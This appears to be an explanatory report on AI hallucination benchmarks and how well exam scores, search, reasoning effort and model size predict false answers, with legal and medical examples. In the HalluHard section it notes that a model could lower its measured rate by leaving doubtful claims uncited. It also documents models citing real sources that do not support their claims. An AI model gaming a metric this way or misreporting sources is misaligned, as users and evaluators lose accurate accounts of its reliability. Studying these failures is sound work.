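| December 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, 4% |

The model with the highest accuracy never had the lowest hallucination rate. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions on this test correctly. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining 61% that they answered wrongly, were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49% of all questions and Grok 4 to 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but ranked first on net score because it answered only about 31% of all questions wrongly.

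The gap was wider in the spring. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means it got about 37% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 55% right and 22% wrong.

Still, the most accurate models improved a great deal over the year. Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 24% of the questions in September, about half GPT-5's share the previous November. Someone who always used the most accurate model available would have seen fewer false answers by autumn, as the popular inference predicts.

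Exam scores are a worse guide to hallucination when comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer model scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam (59.1%, up from 55.5%) and was more accurate on AA-Omniscience (67.2%, up from 65.4%). But its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers went from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so Fable 5.1 gave one more wrong answer for each additional right one. This difference is hardly noticeable in use, but the better exam result clearly didn't bring fewer hallucinations.

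These figures are slightly imprecise because some answers credited to Fable 5 came from Claude Opus 4.8. When its safety filters flag a question, Anthropic passes it to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of its tasks for Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions.

Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026. The model failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, which includes the roughly 12% of all questions that it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly to which it gave a wrong answer, was therefore 12/21, or 57%.

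For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the hallucination rate is known and the overall error rate has to be worked out:

overall error rate = 0.04 × (1 − accuracy)

Even if a Gemini 4 model got every question wrong or declined to answer, it would give false answers to only 4% of them. Neither Gemini 4 model was among the top three on net score, where third place had 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 65%. At 65%, a Gemini 4 model would fail to answer 35 questions in a hundred correctly and give false answers to 1.4 of those. It would therefore give between one and four false answers per hundred questions, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2.

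Fable 5.2 also leads on HLE-Diamond, where Scale Labs puts Gemini 4 Argon about seven points behind the best score. Anyone choosing between the two by exam score would pick Fable 5.2, which gives at least three times as many false answers but also more correct ones. If a Gemini 4 model has 65% accuracy, it does better overall than Fable 5.2 when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one. If its accuracy is 50%, the penalty has to be more than 2.9 times the credit.

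### Exam scores beside hallucination rates

The next table shows exam scores beside results from an early 2026 snapshot of the original AA-Omniscience. The GPQA Diamond scores come from the models' developers, and the HLE scores from the exam's organisers and Scale Labs. The accuracy figures and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | HLE (%) | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) |
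|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November version) | – | 2.7 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| o1 | 78 | 8.0 | 35 | 69 | 45 |
| o3-mini (high) | – | 13.4 | 21 | 79 | 62 |
| o4-mini (high) | 81 | – | 25 | 80 | 60 |
| o3 | 83 | – | 38 | 87 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 21.6 | 39 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 86 | 25.3 | 41 | 82 | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 88 | – | 38 | 51 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 46.4 | 55 | 50 | 22 |

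Exam scores and accuracy mostly rise together, but the hallucination rate rises from GPT-4o to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then falls. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models in one column matches their order in another. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the columns are unrelated.

| Exam | With accuracy | With hallucination rate | With overall error rate |
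|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (six models) | 0.94 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| GPQA Diamond (six models) | 0.77 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

With only six models, a correlation has to be about 0.89 or higher before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the correlation between HLE and accuracy is that strong. For the hallucination rate, even the sign of the correlation depends on which six models are in the sample. The lower row seems to support the popular inference that models with higher exam scores hallucinate less, but largely because of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which abstain far more than most of the others.

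Exam scores are a particularly poor guide to hallucination in small reasoning models. o4-mini scores higher than o1 on GPQA Diamond, but on AA-Omniscience it answers fewer questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of them, compared with 45% for o1. Reasoning training can greatly raise a small model's exam score without giving it the facts that a larger model stores.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers, and an exam that counts only right answers doesn't measure that difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 40% of the questions wrongly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 22%. Similarly, a February 2026 update to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash cut wrong answers from 68% to 39% of all questions, while accuracy fell from 25% to 20%.

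General capability scores don't separate such models well either. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis' general capability scores, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 53.6. Their accuracy on AA-Omniscience is also close, at 55% and 52%, but GPT-5.3 Codex answered 42% of the questions wrong, almost twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jackson and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from their first results. They found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but hallucinated too much to suit factual work, and that the older Llama 3.1 405B was more reliable than several generally stronger models.

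Comparisons with this index are partly circular, because AA-Omniscience is one of its components. In the current version, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate, counted in reverse, another 5%. A model that lowered its hallucination rate from 57% to 4% would gain about 2.7 points on this measure of general capability without solving any more problems. Because some relation between the index and hallucination is built in, the weak relation in the data is more striking.

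A low hallucination rate is not a sign of capability. In the early 2026 snapshot, the ten models with the lowest rates all had an accuracy of 28% or less. This excludes two older Claude Opus models listed at 0%, apparently by mistake, since Jackson and colleagues had measured 48% for one of them at launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning had the lowest rate, 25%, half that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two gave false answers to almost the same share of all questions, 21% and 22%. Haiku's rate was lower because the rate divides false answers by all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and Haiku answered only 14% correctly, a quarter as many as Gemini.

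From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, results on AA-Omniscience also changed in the opposite direction from OpenAI's own at each step. On prompts resembling ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 made more false claims than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 made fewer than either. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell from 49% of all questions for GPT-5 to 32% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 45% for GPT-5.2. The 45% figure is for a higher effort setting, but at medium effort GPT-5.2 was still wrong on 38%. Leaving a doubtful fact out of a long answer and declining to answer a direct question seem to be separate skills, and one can evidently improve while the other gets worse.

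### Larger models know more

Artificial Analysis has compared hallucination rates with model size only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

A single family gives a cleaner comparison, because its members tend to share much of their training. These are the results for five sizes of Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the same early 2026 snapshot:

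| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Abstained or partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 80 | 70 | 18 |
| 9 | 15 | 82 | 70 | 15 |
| 27 | 21 | 80 | 63 | 16 |
| 122 | 25 | 85 | 64 | 11 |
| 397 | 31 | 89 | 61 | 8 |

Across a hundredfold increase in parameters, Qwen models' accuracy rises by almost 19 points. Their hallucination rate also rises, from 80% to 89%, but the share of all questions they answer wrongly falls from 70% to 61%. Whether larger Qwen models hallucinate more or less therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

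A larger model may also recognise more names without having learned much about them, but in this family the extra facts that larger models learned outweighed that effect. The largest model abstained less, so it was more likely to guess when it lacked the answer.

Small models differ almost as much as possible in how readily they guess. Google's Gemma 3 4B had a hallucination rate of 99% in the early 2026 snapshot, while MiniCPM5-1B, about a quarter of its size, later had a rate of 1%. Neither rate has much to do with how much the model knows. Gemma knew 8% of the answers and guessed at nearly everything else, and a model can have a rate of 1% only if it almost never gives a wrong answer, usually because it rarely answers. Size seems to limit how many facts a model can recall, but how it responds to an unfamiliar question depends more on its training.

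### The same models on SimpleQA

A pattern found on one company's test might be specific to that test. SimpleQA provides a check because OpenAI and Kalai et al. published how many questions several of the same models answered correctly and incorrectly. The third column of the table shows the result of applying Artificial Analysis' formula to those figures.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy (%) | SimpleQA: hallucination rate (%) | AA-Omniscience: accuracy (%) | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate (%) |
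|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 97 | 56 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 86 | 41 | 82 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 | 38 | 87 |
| o1 | 47 | 83 | 35 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 21 | 97 | 25 | 80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 25 | 22 | 42 |

The two tests agree well, ranking the models in the same order of accuracy apart from the tie between GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 mini has by far the lowest hallucination rate on both tests, and o1 has the second lowest. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy on both and is among the most likely to guess. Five of the six models have lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, perhaps because its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Effort settings also differ between the tests, so the exact gaps are not very meaningful.

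SimpleQA Verified supports the results on accuracy. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 17.6 points on that test and by 16.9 points on AA-Omniscience. However, Gemini 3 Pro was no less likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 91%, compared with 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers still fell from 53% to 40% of all questions because Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly.

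### Hedges, subjects and search

Asking for the answer alone makes grading easy, but it leaves a model no room to express doubt. One example in the grading instructions is the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, to which the right answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the question counts as not attempted. A bare "Alvin Goldman" would count as wrong. In a normal chat, the same model might write that it was probably Goldman but that the user should check, which would do much less harm. The test doesn't measure how many wrong answers would come with such a warning, so it may make some models look more misleading than they are in conversation.

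This seems unlikely to explain the differences between models. Every model gets the same instruction and is allowed to respond that it doesn't have the answer, and in December 2026 the Gemini 4 models did so almost every time they lacked the right answer.

Rankings also differ by subject, which the overall figures don't show. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. A hospital that chose the top model overall would not have picked the one that did best on health questions. Most of the sources are from English-speaking countries and all the questions are in English, so the ranking may not hold for a question in Korean about Korean tax law, for example.

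The most practical objection to closed-book tests is that people rarely need a model to answer from memory, because most chatbots can search the web. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs enough stored knowledge to search for the right thing. Someone asking about "MCP" in connection with AI tools almost certainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find nothing useful.

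Search also makes a low hallucination rate more valuable. A model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer, whereas one that confidently recalls a false fact may not search. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which recall relatively few facts but often abstain when they lack the answer, may be particularly suitable for work with tools.

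## Whether search and source documents solve the problem

A model with a search tool can look up a date or a name instead of relying on memory. On short factual questions, search removes most wrong answers. Search helps less when a model has to write a detailed answer and cite a source for each claim. In such answers, models often cite a real document for claims that the document doesn't support.

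### From a query to a cited claim

Giving a model outside text to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The text may come from the web or from a company's own files. A typical system works like this:

1. The model decides whether to search and writes a query.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, usually with a short snippet from each.
3. The system opens some of the pages, splits them into blocks of text and selects the blocks closest in meaning to the question.
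4. The model reads those blocks, writes an answer and cites a page for each claim.

Each step in answering from search results can fail. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give under an unusual kind of tenancy. The model may wrongly treat the question as one it can answer without searching. If it does search, there may be no good page, and it should then tell the user so. If the right page exists, the system may select the paragraph on the notice that tenants must give, and the model then accurately repeats a passage that answers a different question. Even with the right paragraph, the model may write "two months" because that period is common elsewhere, and cite the page as the source.

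*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in finding documents from hallucination because the two reflect different abilities. Both can misinform the user, but they need different remedies. A model can still misreport the right paragraph after a better search engine has found it.

One of their examples is a claim that OpenAI's SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The citation details were correct, but the paper stresses that the answers to its questions should not change over time. Someone who followed the reference would have to read the paper to discover the mistake.

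### Search nearly solves short questions

GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, according to Fan and colleagues, so it gets at most 4.9% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same test without search, it got about 49% right and 44% wrong. About 3% of the test's questions are thought to be faulty, so even a perfect model would probably score only about 97%.

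GPT-4o Search Preview, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 90% with search. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model that does reason, got about 71% from memory. So for finding a single name or date, whether the chatbot searches matters more than whether it reasons or its science exam scores.

SimpleQA is well suited to search because each question has one short, undisputed answer that some web page often states outright, so the model only has to find and copy it. Search helped much less on the hard-to-find information in Zhao and colleagues' test, where GPT-5-mini reached only 53% accuracy even with more thinking.

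### Required citations and follow-up questions

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, is meant to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half on obscure papers with 5 to 30. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, such as those from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

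After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two natural follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text, and in law the model must also point to the exact place in the source. These citations make the answers checkable, but they also make the task harder than an ordinary chat. Without search, a model has to recall both what a court decided and where the decision was printed.

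For law, research and medicine, a judging system extracts individual claims together with their citations. It looks for each cited source in up to five rounds of searching and can open full texts, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / all claims that were extracted and could be checked

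A claim counts as a hallucination here if the cited source doesn't fully support it, even if the claim is true. Admissions of uncertainty and uncited claims don't count against a model, so it could lower its hallucination rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks each response as a whole. It fails a response that contains even one nonexistent package or invented function or argument, such as a "read_jsonl" function in pandas, a popular Python library. The benchmark's overall average therefore combines a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per response in coding.

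To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on whether a source existed as cited in 97.0% of cases, and on whether it supported the claim in 87.9%. The students agreed with each other about support in 92.5% of cases. SAFE, an older method that reads only search-engine snippets, agreed with their joint verdict about support in 81.8%, so the new judge's advantage over SAFE is only about seven claims out of roughly 120. Still, even if every disagreement about support were a supported claim that the judge wrongly rejected, these errors would add only about 12 percentage points to a model's hallucination rate.

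### Results with and without search

The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models that Fan and colleagues tested. "Thinking" means the default effort setting.

| Model | Average (%) | Medicine (%) | Research (%) | Law (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no thinking | 71.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 64.8 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 58.8 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 46.4 | 36.8 |
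| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 75.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 56.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 74.6 |

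Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from research and medicine, where the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. In law it fell by 12 points, and in coding it rose by 3, which could be chance. With search, GPT-5.2's rate halved in coding but was 2 points higher in law. Users can't assume that search will help in every field.

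These rates are far above those in OpenAI's tests of long answers, where GPT-5 made false claims about 1% of the time on LongFact, even without search. LongFact asks about well-documented subjects and doesn't require citations, whereas HalluHard deliberately asks for niche details and fails any claim that its citation doesn't fully support. So a 60% rate on HalluHard doesn't mean that 60% of what Claude Opus 4.5 writes in everyday use is false.

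Larger and newer models hallucinated less within each family. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, all with little or no thinking. It was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. These results are better evidence than the AA-Omniscience results that models with higher exam scores hallucinate less. All these models date from 2025, and current models should do better if the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 continued.

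When comparing models from different developers, though, knowing that a model reasons is little help in predicting how often it hallucinates. The Chinese reasoning models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 hallucinated on average 80.1% and 77.1% of the time, more than GPT-5 did with thinking off.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

Search is much better at stopping models from inventing sources than at stopping them from misreporting real ones. Fan and colleagues counted the two failures separately for research questions:

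| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited (%) | Source doesn't support the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

The same claim can have a faulty reference and also lack support from its source. With search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 52.6% of its claims on research questions, but only 6.4% of its claims had a faulty reference. So at least 46% of its claims cited a real paper or page that didn't fully support them. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, the figure is at least 23%.

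Search removes many hallucinations, but those that remain take more work to catch. A made-up reference is easy to detect because a reader who looks for the paper won't find it. With search on, most bad citations lead to a real source, and the user has to read it to find the fault.

Part of the problem is that models often don't read the sources they cite. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then know only a paper's title and abstract and have to guess the details. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often found research papers. They think this likely explains why Claude's claims were better supported. If so, Claude's advantage comes partly from citing pages it could open, and a researcher might still prefer the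 original paper.

### Mistakes that carry over

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer draws on the whole conversation. They often saw models repeat wrong citations. On research questions, about 20% of the incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared later with thinking off, and 12.5% with it on. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 4%.

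Repeated references alone are therefore unlikely to explain the rise for Claude. A model can also repeat a false claim without its citation, or the follow-up questions may have asked for finer detail, which is harder to support.

In coding, the rate fell as conversations went on. The researchers found that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A small fix gives the model fewer chances to invent something than a whole program does.

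### Thinking helped, more effort often did not

Turning thinking on lowered the average hallucination rate by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 points for GPT-5.2, but made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. Search lowered GPT-5.2's rate by much more than thinking did. Python was an exception to the gains in coding. Turning thinking on raised the share of Python responses containing a hallucination from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek. With about 150 responses per setting, any one of these increases could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all three are.

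Fan and colleagues also varied the effort setting on legal questions, without search. For each setting, they took up to five claims from each of 300 answers, for a maximum of 1,500 claims.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate (%) | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4 | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8 | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5 | 1,472 | 882 |
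| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7 | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2 | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7 | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8 | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came between no reasoning effort and low effort, where its hallucination rate fell by almost 18 points. The rate rose by about 5 points at medium effort and fell again at high effort. Claude's rate barely changed. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on short closed-book questions.

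The number of errors can grow even when the error rate stays steady, because models write more when they reason more. Among the claims checked, Claude's hallucinations rose from about 547 at low effort to 651 at high effort, while its supported claims rose from about 637 to 803. A lawyer would get more useful material from the longer answers but would also have more claims to check.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some questions were about things that don't exist, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar", and others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist. The models abstained more readily on the invented items and struggled with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains enough traces of an obscure subject to make a guess seem worthwhile.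 This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline to answer.

GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with thinking on, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek abstained less. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues measured in reasoning models therefore does not occur in all of them.

### Summaries of a supplied document

If the user supplies the document, the model doesn't have to find or choose a source, but it still has to report accurately what the document says. The best-known test of this is a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and hallucination detection tools. Every model summarises the same set of articles, and Vectara's detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles the model declined to summarise.

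On Vectara's original leaderboard, which used about 1,000 articles, the top models had become almost impossible to tell apart. In the August 2025 results, the reasoning model o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% at high effort, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't a reasoning model, had a rate of 0.7%, a difference of about one summary. Not all reasoning models did so well. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, from early 2025, reports a result that surprised the company because R1 was the more impressive reasoner.

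Vectara introduced a harder leaderboard in November 2025, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and about half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device. Hallucination rates rose for most models and were higher for long and complex articles.

This time the well-known reasoning models did badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model with reasoning off by default, had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and models from Mistral and IBM were close behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, then brand new and one of the highest scorers on exams, missed the top 25 with a rate of 13.6%, about four times that of Flash-Lite.

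### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Vectara's prompt may explain part of this. It restricts models to the information in the passage and includes the instruction "Do not infer," but developers train reasoning models to draw inferences from what they are given.

In one of Vectara's sample articles, the writer describes having a first panic attack at 19, in a dorm room bed. A summary that calls the writer a college student at the time would be making a sensible inference that the article doesn't state, and few readers would object. Adding unstated information is riskier with the device manual. The manual says that certain pins are reserved and must be connected in a certain way, and a model might add a reason from its general knowledge of electronics. The reason could be right, but an engineer would assume it came from the manufacturer.

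The leaderboard doesn't separate summaries with harmless additions from those that contradict the article, so one that adds "college student" could count as much as one that reverses a safety instruction. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are closely tied to a model's ability to follow instructions, so they may not cleanly measure how prone it is to hallucinate. But someone summarising a contract needs a model that stays within the text, whether straying from it counts as hallucination or as a failure to follow instructions.

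Summary length may also matter. HHEM scores each summary as a whole, so a summary with more claims has more chances to fail. Vectara limits summaries to 20% of the article's length and publishes their average length, but doesn't adjust hallucination rates for length. No one has shown that either explanation accounts for the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro.

The detector, HHEM, also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara staff, examines its weaknesses and proposes a replacement called FaithJudge, in which a language model judges each summary using human-labelled examples. But the paper also reports that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text they were given, so HHEM's mistakes can't fully explain the high rates.

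Google's FACTS Grounding test covers more than summaries. The model receives a long document and a request, such as a question about the document, and must answer from the document alone. Other language models then judge whether the response properly answers the request and whether the document supports everything in it. The first check fixes a weakness in Vectara's test, where a model could score well by writing one safe sentence about each article.

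FACTS Grounding is now part of a larger set of Google tests that also cover memory, search and questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created this set and had the top model on its leaderboard. Google keeps some of the questions private and accepts models from other companies, which makes the results easier to trust. But the top model overall may not be the best at keeping to a document, because strong results on memory or search can make up for a weaker one on grounding.

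## Law and medicine, from exam results to practice

Lawyers and doctors seldom answer isolated questions. To advise a tenant, a lawyer recalls the law, looks up recent cases, reads the lease and writes a letter, and a model doing this work can make something up at any step. Models have passed bar and medical licensing exams since 2023, so both professions now have evidence on whether models that do well on exams invent few facts.

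### Invented cases and the first legal research tools

Early results in law were poor. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) studied how often general-purpose chatbots made up legal information. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

Those models are now outdated, and legal publishers were already selling tools that search a library of real documents before they answer. The legal technology company Casetext described this method as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such promises in the first preregistered evaluation of these tools, registering their method before they collected results.

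Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted a response as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no proper citations for its factual claims. By this definition, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than these tools, although it had passed the bar exam. Search therefore helped, but a lawyer using the tools could still expect a hallucinated answer to at least one query in six.

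In one example from *Hallucination-Free?*, the Westlaw tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The paragraph supposedly made certain deadlines jurisdictional, which would mean that a court cannot hear a late claim. The Supreme Court had held in 2004 that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional. A multiple-choice exam would be unlikely to expose this kind of error, because candidates don't have to cite where a rule appears.

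Reasoning models have not clearly solved the problem. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still hallucinated in about a third of their claims, even with search. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found, because they counted whole responses rather than individual claims.

The vendors have become more careful about what they promise. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* notes that many now use the phrase "trust but verify". In 2026 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still warned that research tools hallucinate even with retrieval, but its rates come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested products from 2024.

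### Complete legal tasks

The best evidence on current reasoning models comes from complete pieces of legal work. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Each task gives the model an instruction and a client's documents, and the model must produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*).

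LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* describes one example, a fictional $458 million takeover. The model has to read eight major contracts and several related documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents, and the model gets credit only if it meets all 57.

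Artificial Analysis runs its own version of LAB on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports the first results, in which Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks, 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models completed none. But a memo could meet every criterion and still describe a clause that isn't in the contract. Harvey had found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations were a primary factor in which documents lawyers preferred, so the two companies added a check for hallucinations.

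In the new version, which Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes, the check compares every document the model writes with the task's source files. If the document contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, the task earns nothing. Smaller errors don't affect the score. These are some of the results from early December 2026:

| Model and effort | Tasks completed without a material hallucination (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
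|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2, max | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 8.1 | 90.5 | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full, max | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 6.4 | 89.3 | 0.56 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond and recalls more facts on AA-Omniscience, but in legal work at maximum effort it produced more than twelve times as many material hallucinations. Its rate works out to about 90 hallucinations over 120 tasks, compared with about 7 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

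The developer was a much better predictor of hallucination. Among the top 15 entries on the leaderboard, the eight from OpenAI had between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and the seven from other companies had between 0.36 and 1.68. One of the three judge models is OpenAI's, but Artificial Analysis found little sign that judges favored their own company's models, and one biased judge out of three could hardly explain so wide a gap.

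Meeting more of the criteria wasn't associated with fewer hallucinations either. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria among the top 15 and had by far the most material hallucinations. A rubric mostly checks for what a memo should contain, so it can easily miss a false addition. A thorough memo may also contain more statements, both true and false.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed almost twice as many tasks at maximum reasoning effort as at medium, but it didn't hallucinate less. Its material hallucinations went from about four to about seven over the 120 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2's rate rose from 0.56 to 0.75 per task.

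Vals AI, another independent tester, runs LAB without the hallucination check. On its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon completes the most tasks (27.1%), and Meta's Muse Wonder Full (23.3%) is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (16.3%). On the leaderboard that includes the check, Muse Wonder Full is slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The check is a likely reason for the difference, but Vals AI warns against comparing the two leaderboards because they use different judges and different software to run the models.

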